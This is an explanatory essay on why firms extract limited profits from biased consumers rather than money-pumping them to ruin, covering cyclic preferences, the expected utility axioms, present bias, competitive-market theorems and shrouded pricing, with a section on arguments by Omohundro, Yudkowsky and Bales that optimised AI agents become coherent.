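# Why firms take limited profits from biased consumers instead of money-pumping them to ruin

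## What a money pump is and how it differs from ruin

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person who makes it, that leaves her worse off for certain than if she had not traded. Philosophers use the idea to argue that inconsistent preferences are irrational. Some economists have also argued that people with such preferences cannot matter much in a market, because their trades would bankrupt them. Ordinary commerce does not fit this second argument well. Laibson's lecture slides, *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018), put the extra fees that a typical bank customer pays at $90 a year. After ten years, a customer who never planned for those fees has paid $900, but she is still a customer with a salary, and the bank has not tried to empty her account. It is not obvious why the bank takes only $90 a year from her mistake.

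### The three-item cycle

Suppose someone owns item A and has $100. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay $1 to swap any item for one she prefers. A trader who owns B and C makes her three offers.

| Trade | She hands over | She receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $1 | C | $99 |
| 2 | C and $1 | B | $98 |
| 3 | B and $1 | A | $97 |

She now holds A again, the trader holds B and C again, and she has paid the trader $3. She never accepted a swap she disliked.

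Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces the argument to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, in which the victim is choosing between academic posts. Their example shows how a fairly sensible person might form cyclic preferences. A full professorship pays $5,000, an associate professorship $5,500 and an assistant professorship $6,000. The extra prestige of each step up in rank seems to him worth more than the $500 he would lose, so he prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. But he prefers assistant to full, because the difference in pay is then $1,000, which matters more to him than the prestige. In the version in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a dean charges $20 for each change of contract until the victim has his original contract back, and then starts again.

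The $1 price is an assumption that can fail. The forum post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* points out that someone might prefer A to B by less than any payment she could make. Gustafsson replies to this sort of worry that a strict preference must have some margin, so she would pay some sum, perhaps a tiny one. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) also treats two of the three payments as superfluous, because two free swaps followed by one that costs a cent leave the agent with A and a cent less than she could have had.

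### The axioms

The cycle violates one of the four axioms of expected utility theory. Under this theory, a rational agent ranks uncertain prospects by the utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability. An agent who satisfies all four axioms is coherent.

- Under transitivity, someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C.
- Under completeness, she can rank any two options or is indifferent between them, unlike a person who can neither choose between an apple and an orange nor call them equal.
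- Under independence, mixing the same chance of some third outcome into two prospects does not reverse her preference between them. People often break this one: they take a sure $1 million over an even chance of $3 million, yet prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million.
- Under continuity, if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse. A person who would accept no risk of death, however small, for a second candy bar violates it.

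The axiom an agent violates affects whether a trader can exploit her more than once. Armstrong (2009), in *Money pumping*, distinguishes a "strong" pump, which returns both parties to exactly where they started, from a "weak" one, in which a lottery is resolved along the way. An agent with intransitive preferences is open to a strong pump, which the trader can repeat immediately. An agent whose preferences are transitive but violate independence is open only to a weak pump, so the trader collects once and must then wait for another suitable lottery, which may never come.

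These results concern agents who judge each offer without considering later ones. Armstrong concedes that a person who violates independence can protect herself by looking ahead. Cubitt and Sugden, in *On money pumps* (2001), showed that behaviour can be invulnerable to money pumps even if it satisfies none of the standard consistency assumptions.

### Sure loss, repeatable loss and ruin

Under the definitions in current use, a money pump need only cause a small loss. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) counts agents as subject to a pump if they will give up, for no gain, what they could have kept for free. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) defines the loss as a sequence of trades that strictly reduces what the consumer started with. Losing one cent satisfies either definition. Descriptions of money pumps often suggest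 much larger losses, as when Gustafsson describes a professor as "brought to ruin" after the dean has collected $60.

A sure loss occurs however events turn out, but it may be small and happen only once. A repeatable loss is one the trader can inflict again on the same person. Ruin means that she has lost all, or nearly all, that she owns or can borrow. In the example above, the sure loss is $3. Ruin takes 33 full rounds, which cost her $99, plus one more swap for the last dollar.

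A cycle of preferences is enough to take her first $3, but taking her last dollar also requires the preferences to persist. She must still be willing to pay $1 for each swap when she has only $5 left, and going round the cycle ten times must not have changed her preferences. Someone who pays for prestige when she has plenty of money may well stop when she has little left. Philosophers usually stipulate that the preferences persist, but Armstrong describes the draining as continuing until the cash runs out or the preferences change.

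She must also fail to notice what is happening, or notice and carry on regardless. One commenter on Armstrong's post imagines the victim objecting that she would catch on after a round or two and stop talking to the trader, but doubts that this would save her, since other traders could take their turns over several years. That is possible, but only if enough traders recognise the weakness and think exploiting it is worth their time. It may not be, because *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* suggests, as one explanation for the shortage of clear cases, that the gain on each transaction is usually too small to bother with. The trader can also continue only while the victim has money left. The loss can be repeated whenever these conditions hold for another round, but it ruins her only if they keep holding until her money is gone.

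As an exception, a money pump can work even on a victim who knows all the offers in advance. In the three-trade cycle this knowledge protects her. She can see that if she accepts B she will go on to pay for A, so she buys C, which she prefers to A, and stops. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz therefore change the order. The trader first asks for a small payment to leave her with A. If she refuses, the trader offers B for A, and if she refuses that, C for A. The dealing ends as soon as she accepts anything. She knows she would take C at the last offer, so the middle offer is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. Refusing to pay at the start therefore leads to B, and because she prefers A with slightly less money to B, she pays to keep what she already had.

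They then extend this scheme into a chain of about a hundred million offers, each a cent cheaper than the one before, and the victim pays more than $1 million at the first offer. This ruins the victim without repetition or inattention, but only if the victim has the million, knows the whole chain, and has preferences for A over B, B over C and C over A that each survive a one-cent difference in price at every level of loss. No shop or bank deals with anyone like that. Gustafsson says the argument does not assume such situations are likely to arise, since it targets the structure of the preferences.

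### How real customers go wrong

Behavioural economists have mostly studied a different inconsistency, in which people make a plan and then change it when the time comes to act. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), a person chooses between seven hours of an unpleasant task on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They expect that virtually everyone asked on February 1 would choose the seven hours, but that on April 1 most would put the work off. They call this tendency present bias. In the usual model, ignoring ordinary long-run discounting, a person multiplies everything in the future by a factor β between 0 and 1. In February both tasks are in the future, so she compares 7β with 8β and chooses the shorter task. On April 1 she compares 7 with 8β, and she delays if β is below 7/8.

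What happens next depends on whether she foresees this. A naive person doesn't, and may predict hundreds of times that she will start a diet tomorrow (O'Donoghue and Rabin 2015, *Present Bias*). A sophisticated person expects to weaken and plans for it, for instance by joining a Christmas club, a savings scheme that keeps the money out of reach until the holidays. Most people are probably somewhere in between. Economists also use "naive" and "sophisticated" to describe whether buyers foresee later charges. Laibson found a printer on sale for $29.99 and calculated that ink for 500 pages a month over four years would cost $2,400. A naive buyer compares printer prices and ignores the cost of ink. A sophisticated buyer looks up cartridge prices first, though in a survey Laibson cites, only 3 percent of buyers reported having known the ink price per page.

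However biased a customer is, she can still refuse an offer, so a firm can only sell her something that looks at least as good to her as refusing. Economists call this limit the participation constraint. A filmgoer who thinks an evening at the cinema is worth $15 will not buy a $16 ticket, whatever her other biases. Charges she overlooks are left out of this comparison, so they matter a lot in models of firms' pricing.

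A worked example in Laibson's slides shows how tightly this constraint can bind. A naive consumer has 3 units to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. Her utility is logarithmic, so each extra unit in a day adds less than the last, and she gives every future day half the weight of today. A monopolist offers her roughly 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 in exchange. She is indifferent between the two plans and accepts, and the monopolist keeps about 0.17 units. Today she considers an even split between the two later days ideal, but when tomorrow arrives she wants to consume more immediately. She then exchanges the remaining 1.46 and 1.46 for 1.84 and 0.92, losing about another 0.16 units.

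She ends up with less on each of the three days than she started with. Laibson calls this a Dutch book, a set of bets or trades that guarantees a loss, and economists often use the term as a synonym for money pump. Her total loss is about a third of a unit out of six, or under 6 percent. The monopolist makes take-it-or-leave-it offers and gives her only what she needs to accept, but it can't take much more over three days because every offer has to look as good as refusal. A sophisticated consumer with the same preferences loses nothing.

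### Overcharges that are not pumps

Even that consumer's preferences are not cyclic in the A, B, C sense; they change from one day to the next, and she fails to predict it. The problem is simpler with most of the charges on which Laibson says customers make mistakes, including bank fees, credit-card interest, mutual-fund fees and hotel extras. The customer does not know the price or does not think about it. She may rank bank accounts transitively, preferring cheap ones to expensive ones, but be wrong about which kind she has.

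Gustafsson would not count this as a money pump, because the exploiter in a money pump may not rely on anything the agent doesn't know. Losing to a better-informed trader need not be a sign of irrationality. Economists sometimes use the term more loosely. In *Money Pumps in the Market*, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008) study people who buy a lottery if one earlier buyer had a good experience with it. A trader can exploit this faulty decision rule to sell them a harmful deal, without any cycle in their preferences. The looser usage is reasonable in a study of exploitation, but it makes it easy to apply conclusions about cyclic preferences to customers who don't have them.

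A money pump also leaves its victim worse off than if she had never traded, while an overcharge leaves her worse off than she would have been at a lower price. Suppose the bank account is worth $200 a year to the customer who pays $90 in unexpected fees. She has overpaid, but she is still $110 a year better off than she would be without an account, so she can go on overpaying for decades without getting any nearer to ruin. Fees of $250 would leave her worse off than having no account, and the case would begin to resemble a pump.

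## The view that exploitable agents will be drained or forced to change

A bank customer who overpays for decades is hard to reconcile with the view that markets get rid of inconsistent people. Economists have taken this view of consumers, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since taken a similar view of machines. They argue that an agent that keeps losing resources through its own inconsistency will either run out or become consistent.

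### Bankruptcy and rarity

According to Laibson, economists use money-pump arguments to rule out certain tastes and beliefs. They first show that a consumer's preferences expose her to a money pump, then continue the argument in one of two ways.

One argument, the bankruptcy inference, is that trades exploiting a consumer's inconsistent preferences will bankrupt her, so consumers like her will not play an important role in the economy. Someone with no money has no effect on prices, so economists can leave her out when explaining prices.

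The other is the rarity inference, which holds that because trades of this kind are uncommon, the preferences that would lead to them must be uncommon too. This inference doesn't require anyone to go bankrupt, but it does require that traders would offer such trades if there were customers for them. Suppose a tenth of shoppers had cyclic preferences, but traders couldn't tell which shoppers, or a round of swaps earned less than the trader's time was worth. Economists would see hardly any money pumps and would wrongly conclude that hardly anyone had cyclic preferences. Laibson himself goes on to present a theorem in which competition removes these trades even when consumers are inconsistent, and Laibson and Yariv accept that the absence of Dutch books does not by itself distinguish standard preferences from non-standard ones.

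The inferences to bankruptcy and to rarity are hard to reconcile, since the first requires repeated trades and the second starts from the observation that such trades seldom happen. New consumers enter the market every year, presumably with much the same weaknesses as their parents, so there should still be a steady supply of newly ruined people even if the trades used to be common and earlier victims have since gone broke or learned.

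### Omohundro on wasted resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied the idea to AI in a series of talks in 2007 and 2008. The classic proofs of expected utility theory start from axioms, and it is hard to argue that a machine with a complicated history must obey any particular set of them. He thought it more persuasive to show that breaking the axioms leaves an agent worse off. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, therefore defined a vulnerability as something that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own perspective. By resources he meant space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work).

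Omohundro's example is a man with cyclic preferences over Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley, who drives around all three and ends up where he started, having wasted time and fuel. Omohundro also remembered a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, coming back every day for a month. No one profited from either mistake. He was sure that if the species had evolved among shiny bumpers, males that ignored them would have had more offspring than those that attacked them.

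In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro added that adversaries have an incentive to find a person's irrationalities and take money from her. He thought this pushes people in a market towards more rational behaviour, much as competition between species does in evolution. Both pressures act only on weaknesses that someone is currently exploiting. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, gave this limit as the reason why humans are not fully rational. People also can't change themselves at will.

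Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that a self-improving AI would inspect its own design, look for weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet, and remove them. He therefore expected such a system to come closer than any human to the rational agent of economics textbooks. However, he thought it would make a repair only if doing so did not take too many resources, and he predicted only that systems will strive to approximate rational economic behaviour.

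Omohundro sometimes described very large losses, saying that circular preferences can "use up all your resources" and that vulnerabilities leave a system open to "loss or possible death". But a gallon of wasted gasoline is enough to meet his definition, and his argument works even if the losses are no larger than that. The adversaries in his talks want the victim's money, but he never supposed that they want to ruin her.

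### Yudkowsky on visible losses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, developed the argument on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays. In *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* (2015), the agent takes three taxi rides at $50 each and ends up back in Berkeley, $150 poorer. Yudkowsky notes that the agent may be willing to spend more, but one loop is enough for his argument.

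In another of his examples, a switch decides whether a woman gets a 10 percent chance of $1 million or a 9 percent chance of $5 million. She prefers the bigger prize and pays a cent to set the switch that way. Then the first of two ten-sided dice comes up in her favour, so the choice is now between a certain $1 million and a 90 percent chance of $5 million. She prefers certainty and pays another cent to put the switch back. Because her preferences violate independence, she has paid two cents to end up with the switch where it started.

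Yudkowsky expects optimisation to remove behaviour like this, where optimisation is any process that makes a system better at what it does. Programmers who see their AI spending $150 on circular taxi rides will want to fix it. A training process that rewards good results will favour systems that don't take such rides. The agent may also notice the waste itself. None of this requires anyone to know the axioms, only to see that money has been spent for nothing. Ruin would make the last route harder, since an agent has to survive its losses to learn from them.

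Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* provides a supporting premise. An AI powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will probably have been strongly optimised already, or will optimise itself once it is powerful. The exception would be a system whose builders made it powerful by running known algorithms on a great deal of computing power, then somehow prevented it from modifying itself or creating other agents.

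He expects that humans will be unable to name in advance any large inconsistency in a highly optimised agent, because any inconsistency simple enough for people to predict is also simple enough for the agent to remove. He also expects any predictable inconsistency big enough for people to care about to do enough damage to be worth removing, though he concedes that inconsistencies that do no damage may be an exception. He does not predict perfect consistency, which he thinks would take too much computation.

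An agent's choices can get it less of what it wants even if no trader exploits it and its bank balance doesn't shrink. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a hospital administrator has a budget of $100 million and cares only about how many lives he saves. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he buys the transplant and turns down the machine, he spends the same budget and nobody cheats him, but he saves fewer people than he could have.

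### The argument as Bales reconstructs it

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, turned this reasoning into explicit premises so that he could test it. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, applied it to artificial general intelligence, by which he meant AI at least roughly comparable to humans across cognitive tasks. The argument has two main premises and a third that makes the conclusion useful:

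1. **Exploitability.** For each of the four axioms, a series of trades exists that would lead an agent who violates it to a guaranteed loss.
2. **Avoidance.** Artificial general intelligence will not be exploitable in this way.
3. **Informativeness.** Knowing that these systems act as if they maximise expected utility helps people make practically useful predictions about what they will do.

If the first two premises are true, such systems will satisfy all four axioms. A representation theorem shows that any agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility, although it need not calculate any utilities internally.

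The case for Avoidance resembles Yudkowsky's. Developers will work hard to make these systems competent. They will keep and improve the more capable ones and drop the rest, probably with help from AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this work should also make it less exploitable. The representation theorem can't replace this step, because something still has to make an exploitable AI change. According to *AI prediction case study 5*, an analysis of Omohundro's paper, the theorem shows that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is open to exploitation by other agents or by its environment, but it does not directly imply that an AI will become a maximiser.

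Bales rejects all three premises, at least as they stand. His version of the argument still helps to show how little loss it requires, because it sets no minimum, like the usual definitions of a money pump. So the economists' bankruptcy inference is the only argument here that depends on ruin, and even that doesn't require anyone to intend it. A trader who only wants the next dollar would ruin the consumer if the trader kept coming back.

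### How small losses could be enough

Repetition can turn a small loss into a large one. Suppose an agent has no income and loses 0.5 percent of its wealth each time it completes a cycle. After *n* cycles, it has 0.995ⁿ of its starting wealth.

| Cycles | Left of $100,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | $99,500 |
| 100 | $60,577 |
| 500 | $8,157 |
| 1,000 | $665 |

Half the money is gone after 139 cycles, and $665 of the original $100,000 is left after 1,000. The agent pays $500 in the first cycle but only about $3 in the thousandth, which is more plausible than a fixed price per swap. The balance never reaches zero, but a loss that large is ruin by any ordinary standard.

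How fast the agent loses its wealth depends on how often the cycle repeats. At one cycle a day, the agent is down to $665 in under three years, but at one cycle a year, it still has 78 percent of its wealth after 50 years.

Several exploiters can drain an agent faster even if none of them is greedy. If ten traders each take the agent through the cycle of trades once a month, and each takes half a percent of its wealth each time, the agent loses 45 percent of its wealth in the first year and 99 percent in less than eight years. Each trader may think of its own share as moderate. If one trader holds back, the other nine can still take the money it leaves.

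Income makes a bigger difference. If an agent loses 0.5 percent of its savings each cycle and then adds $100, its savings will settle at $20,000, where the loss equals the deposit. It can then go on losing $100 a cycle indefinitely. Most consumers are closer to this case than to the one in the table, since their wages arrive whether or not they wasted money last month.

The conclusion of the bankruptcy inference, that inconsistent consumers won't matter much, would still hold if they merely became poor relative to everyone else. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, earn the same rate of return and reinvest everything, but one loses 0.5 percent of its wealth per cycle. After 1,000 cycles, that group owns under 1 percent of the total, even if returns were high enough to make it richer than when it began. This seems a reasonable worry about investors, but it is much less convincing for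 people who live mainly on their wages.

Losses can also accumulate without an exploiter. Someone with cyclic preferences over three cities might move whenever a job comes up in the one she prefers to her own, and pay $3,000 for a truck each time. The moving company charges everyone the same and knows nothing about her preferences. Bales accepts that events can lead an agent through a losing sequence like this, but thinks this justifies only a limited immunity, of a kind likely to arise naturally. An adversary could also look for weaknesses that ordinary life would never expose. So the case for complete consistency, rather than consistency in common situations, seems to depend on there being an adversary.

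### What has to be true

For inconsistent agents to end up drained or reformed, several things have to be true of the world.

- The agent must keep meeting losing offers or losing runs of events. If competition between traders removes the offers, being inconsistent may cost very little.
- For draining, the losses must outrun the agent's income. For a consumer to lose her importance in the market, they must at least leave her much poorer than other people.
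- Exploiters must go on taking money while there is any left, either alone or in turn. A firm that earns more by keeping a customer than by emptying her account has a reason to stop early.
- An agent that is going to be drained must carry on accepting the trades. An agent that is going to change must notice the loss, work out what caused it, and be able to fix the cause for less than the loss is worth. People who never connect the fee with their own behaviour will not reform, however long they pay it.
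- There must be no stable middle ground, in which the loss is too small to exhaust the agent and too small to be worth the trouble of changing. The bank customer who pays $90 a year may be in that position.

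## The view that competition protects inconsistent consumers

A customer's mistake may cost her very little if several sellers compete for her money. Laibson imagines someone who thinks that eating an apple will save her life and would pay $10 million for one. She still pays the ordinary price, because shops charge everybody the same. If she thinks that only one farm's apples will save her, and the farmer knows it, he can charge her a fortune. She is no more mistaken than before, but now nobody else can sell her what she wants.

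Laibson and Yariv showed that competition among traders protects many consumers with inconsistent preferences from money pumps that a lone trader could run.

### What monopolists can take in three days

The naive consumer in Laibson's slides, who starts with 3, 2 and 1 units for three successive days, loses about 5.6 percent of them to traders who have no rivals. On day one she ranks plans by

ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

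where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she consumes on each day. Her original plan scores 1.445, and the cheapest plan with the same score has amounts in the ratio 2:1:1, which is why the first trader offers her (2.91, 1.46, 1.46).

On day two she ranks plans by ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃. Of the plans she likes as much as an even split, the one with the smallest total now gives her twice as much on day two as on day three. She gives up 0.54 units tomorrow to get 0.38 more today, which seems fair to her at the time.

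The first trade would not have been a mistake for someone with stable preferences, because she would have paid 0.17 units for an even split between the later days and then kept it. The inconsistent consumer pays for the even split and then pays again to get rid of it.

Each trader takes as much as possible, since none gains by leaving her anything for the next. But because she can refuse, each can earn only the difference between the value of her holdings and the cost of the cheapest plan she likes equally well. After she trades, no one can take more until her preferences change again, which happens only once, on day two. By day three she has only one day's consumption left and nothing to exchange it for.

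She would lose more if her preferences changed more. If she gave future days a tenth of the weight of the present instead of half, she would lose 32 percent of what she then held in the trade on day two, compared with 5.5 percent in Laibson's version. So her total loss is small both because her bias is fairly mild and because she is free to refuse.

### What changes when traders compete

Suppose a second trader arrives on day one. He can offer her (2.95, 1.475, 1.475), which she prefers to the first trader's offer, and still keep 0.10 units. Other traders can outbid him in turn, until the offer reaches (3, 1.5, 1.5), which uses all six units and leaves the winning trader no profit. On day two, the same process takes her from (1.5, 1.5) to (2, 1).

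| | Monopolists | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 (total 6) | 3, 2, 1 (total 6) |
| After the trade on day one | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 (total 5.83) | 3, 1.5, 1.5 (total 6) |
| After the trade on day two | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 (total 5.67) | 3, 2, 1 (total 6) |

The consumer has changed her mind and ended up back where she started, without losing anything. In this market, a unit on one day trades for a unit on any other day. Trading at those prices can change when she consumes but not the total value of what she holds, so it can't leave her with less on every day.

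Much the same should happen to the woman with cyclic preferences over A, B and C. If one trader charges her $1 for a swap that costs him almost nothing, another can offer it for 50 cents, and the price should fall until it only just covers the cost. Competition wouldn't change her preferences, so she would still go round the cycle. At a tenth of a cent per swap, she would lose $3 over a thousand rounds, the same amount the first trader took in one round.

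### The conditions of the theorem

Laibson and Yariv prove that no consumer in a competitive equilibrium makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with, even if she is completely wrong about her own future behaviour. In such an equilibrium, prices balance supply and demand, and each person does what seems best to her given her beliefs.

Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, state two conditions. Consumers must know current and future prices, which must stay fixed as time passes. Their preferences must also be time-separable, meaning the value they place on one day's consumption does not depend on what they consume on other days.

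The theorem's condition on prices excludes a lot of ordinary overcharging. The theorem still applies to a consumer who is wrong about whether she will save next month, but not to one who doesn't know what her bank charges for an overdraft.

Separability rules out stranger cases. Selden and Wei adapt a counterexample from Laibson and Yariv in which a consumer cares on day one only about what she consumes on day three. In one version, she will maximise ln(c₁ + ½c₂ + c₃) + c₂ on day two. At equal prices, she will save only 0.2 units for day three if she reaches day two with 0.8, but she will save all 0.5 if she reaches it with 0.5. Because she foresees this, she does better to give away 0.3 units on day one. Eating them that day wouldn't help, because she would then save nothing for day three. She loses part of her endowment even though she predicts her own behaviour correctly. Real customers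 like this are hard to imagine, so the example seems a weak reason to doubt that the theorem applies to ordinary shoppers.

Selden and Wei also prove that some preferences are safe without being separable. They call a consumer "effectively consistent" if she would consume the same amounts whether or not she foresaw her change of taste, and if one unchanging set of preferences would explain those amounts. Laibson's consumer also fits this description. A perfectly consistent person who gave the three days weights of 1, ⅔ and ⅓ would also divide six units into 3, 2 and 1. An economist who saw only their consumption could not tell the two apart. This is a further problem for inferring that inconsistent people are rare from the rarity of money pumps.

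The argument also requires trading to be free. In the 2004 version of their paper, Laibson and Yariv found that once trades have a cost, Dutch books become plausible, but only for people with inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. In the three-day example, if each trade uses up 0.01 units in paperwork, the naive consumer will gladly accept that loss on day one because she expects to trade only once. On day two she trades again, so she finishes with her original plan minus about 0.02 units, however many traders are competing for her business. A sophisticated consumer would foresee ending up where she began and wouldn't trade.

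### Sugden's competing arbitrageurs

The economist Robert Sugden's *The opportunity criterion* (2004) models an economy in which rational arbitrageurs, who profit by buying at low prices and selling at high ones, compete to trade with consumers whose preferences need not be coherent. On one interpretation of his result, the overall effects of money pumps are benign under competition.

*How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2012) presents a later model that makes the mechanism easier to follow. Sugden works through an example in *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*. Each consumer starts with one unit of wine and one of money, which stands for everything else he might consume, and these have to last for two periods. In the first period he cares three times as much about money as about wine, and he expects to feel the same way in the second. But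 in the second period he cares three times as much about wine as about money.

If consumers trade only with one another, wine costs a third of a unit of money in the first period and 3 units in the second. Anyone who foresaw this could buy wine early and sell it for nine times the price. But if many traders do this, their buying raises the early price and their selling lowers the later one until both are 1 and no profit remains. Each consumer then sells half a unit of wine in the first period and buys it back in the second for what he was paid. Over the two periods he consumes one unit of each good, which is what he started with.

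Sugden doesn't regard this consumer as a victim, because the traders have kept wine for him until he wanted it. Similarly, a seaside café owner might order extra crab on a Friday because she expects people to abandon their weekend chores if the sun comes out, even though they don't yet know that they will come.

Sugden (2016), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, proves a more general result. If each good has a single price at which supply equals demand, every group of people has the chance to make any feasible trade among themselves that all of them might want. His only assumption about how people choose is that nobody has a reason to take less money when everything else is equal. The proof uses the same accounting as the three-day example. Someone who complains that he missed a bargain is in effect asking for goods worth more than those he brought to market.

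The number of people in the market also matters. When only two people trade, a gap can persist between the price at which one may buy and the price at which he may sell. If another person faces the same gap, those two could trade with each other at a price in between. Sugden shows that as an economy grows, any arrangement that isn't very close to a single price leaves some of these trades unmade.

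### Losses that competition leaves in place

A consumer can be worse off after trading in a competitive market even if nobody takes anything from her. Laibson changes the consumer's starting plan to (2.5, 2, 1.5). On day one she trades at equal prices to (3, 1.5, 1.5), and on day two to (3, 2, 1). She still has six units, so this isn't a Dutch book. But she has moved half a unit from the last day to the first, and on each of the three days she prefers the original plan to the one she ends up with.

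- By her day-one preferences the original plan scores 1.466 and the final one 1.445, because she dislikes having so much today and so little on day three.
- On day two she has the same 2 units to consume as before, but less to look forward to.
- On day three she has 1 unit instead of 1.5.

Foresight alone doesn't help her. A sophisticated consumer knows that on day two she will divide whatever is left in the ratio 2:1. If she consumes only 2.5 units on day one, she will end up with about (2.5, 2.33, 1.17), which she likes even less than (3, 2, 1). So she consumes 3 units on day one and ends up with (3, 2, 1), the same as the naive consumer.

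She could escape by paying someone to hold her to a plan, but Laibson lists several obstacles. The contract would have to allow for unexpected events, only a sophisticated consumer would buy it, and a mistake she couldn't reverse would be expensive. The contract would also have to prevent third parties from undoing it. This last condition is a problem for the view that competition protects her, because a competitive market should supply rival traders who offer to release her early.

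Whether this counts as harm depends on what competition is supposed to protect. Sugden would say that each day the consumer got what she wanted and was willing to pay for. Laibson compares the plan she began with to the one she ends up with, and finds that the final plan is worse by her preferences on every day, including the day she starts trading. Laibson's comparison seems more worrying here because it does not depend on favouring her long-term plans over her impulses.

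Loans can do more damage. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, model lenders who compete by offering cheap terms to borrowers who repay quickly and imposing large penalties on those who delay. Most borrowers who misjudge their self-control borrow too much, put off repayment and pay the penalty, and their welfare losses are large. Unlike Laibson's consumer, who could change her plan on day two at the market price, these borrowers can change theirs only at a price set by the contract they have already signed. Lenders competed for them only before they signed, when they were still wrong about when they would repay.

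Competition may not be the main factor in how large these losses are. *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2021) proves that the welfare loss from present bias vanishes as contracts cover longer periods, even when firms hold all the bargaining power. The loss does not vanish if firms can't offer exclusive contracts or don't know how present-biased their customers are.

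In *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, Chatterjee and Garrett (2026) find that competition leaves an inefficiency, even over long horizons, when a borrower overestimates how often she will feel patient. Competing lenders cater to the patient person she expects to be. Chatterjee and Garrett judge the outcome by the impatient preferences she turns out to have, and conclude that she consumes too late. Heidhues and Kőszegi also find a loss under competition, but they judge by borrowers' long-run preferences and conclude that borrowers repay too late, which means that they consume too early.

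### Speculation in a worthless asset

A single trader can easily exploit the consumers Rubinstein and Spiegler study, who buy if one earlier buyer had a good experience. Suppose he sells a ticket for just under $10 that has an even chance of winning $10. Winners come out slightly ahead, so anyone who asks a winner buys a ticket. About half of those who ask an earlier buyer will therefore buy, and they lose nearly $5 each on average. Their rule gives them no reason to stop as the stakes rise, so with a $1,000 prize and a ticket priced just under $1,000, they would lose nearly $500 each on average.

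Rubinstein and Spiegler show that a market can exploit these people too, through speculation in an asset with no intrinsic value. Someone who bought it cheaply and sold it for more can report a good experience, which persuades the next person to buy. But the asset never pays anything, so whatever one holder gains comes from another.

In their 2006 working paper, Rubinstein and Spiegler found that the market mechanism limits how much speculators can exploit these buyers. That seems plausible, since a lone trader can choose the odds and the price to suit his victims, while speculators have to deal at prices that other people will accept. But these buyers, who misjudge what they are buying, are still less protected than Laibson and Yariv's consumers, who know the prices and misjudge only themselves.

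### Rivals and restraint

Competing traders in these models offer the customer better terms only because someone else would otherwise get the trade, not for her sake or to keep her as a customer. If she had nowhere else to go, they would take everything she let them take, as the monopolists do in the three-day example.

Competition protects an inconsistent consumer only if firms offer her the same trade at the same time and she can compare their terms. The ten traders who each took half a percent of an agent's wealth every month took turns instead, so together they depleted it faster than one trader would have. A customer who sees one offer at a time, or who can't leave a contract she has signed, is in the same position as a monopolist's customer, however many firms there are.

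If competition were what kept losses small, firms would earn no extra profit from customers who make mistakes. A bank that collects $90 a year in unexpected fees from a customer would either lack effective rivals or return the money in some other way. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018), in *Behavioral Industrial Organization*, find that competition protects customers even from charges they ignore in the simplest case, but not in many of the more complicated ones.

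## The view that firms take a limited hidden price

A bank can collect $90 a year in fees its customers never planned for and still make no more money than it would from customers who knew about them, because it may spend the $90 on free accounts and gifts to attract people from its rivals. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) models markets like this, where some customers compare advertised prices and ignore later charges. Heidhues and Kőszegi generalise the model. In their version, firms take as much as they can through the charges customers ignore, but a ceiling on those charges limits how much customers lose.

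### A visible price and a hidden one

Two firms sell similar products, which cost c to supply and are worth v to each buyer. Each firm sets a visible price f, which everyone compares, and a hidden price a, which naive buyers ignore when they choose a firm but pay afterwards. The hidden price cannot exceed a ceiling, a_max. A share α of buyers are naive. The others are sophisticated, and in the simplest version of the model they avoid the hidden price at no cost.

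The firms also have some market power, measured by t. They stand at opposite ends of a street with buyers spread evenly along it, and t is the cost of travelling its whole length. It can also represent a preference for one brand over the other. If t is zero, a firm can win every buyer with the smallest price cut, but if t is large, it can charge more than its rival and keep most of its customers.

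A higher hidden price loses a firm no customers, so both firms set it at the ceiling. It then brings in α·a_max from the average customer. Customers are now worth more to the firms, which cut their visible prices until they have given this money away. The result is

f = min{c + t − α·a_max, v} and a = a_max.

The second term, v, applies when a firm has so much market power that only the buyer's willingness to pay limits its visible price.

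Suppose v is 10, c is 6, t is 1 and a_max is 3. If all buyers are naive, the visible price is 6 + 1 − 3 = 4, and they pay 4 + 3 = 7 in total. Fully informed buyers would also pay 7, so the naive buyers' mistake costs them nothing. Competition protects them, as in Laibson and Yariv's theorem, although here the buyers don't know what they will pay.

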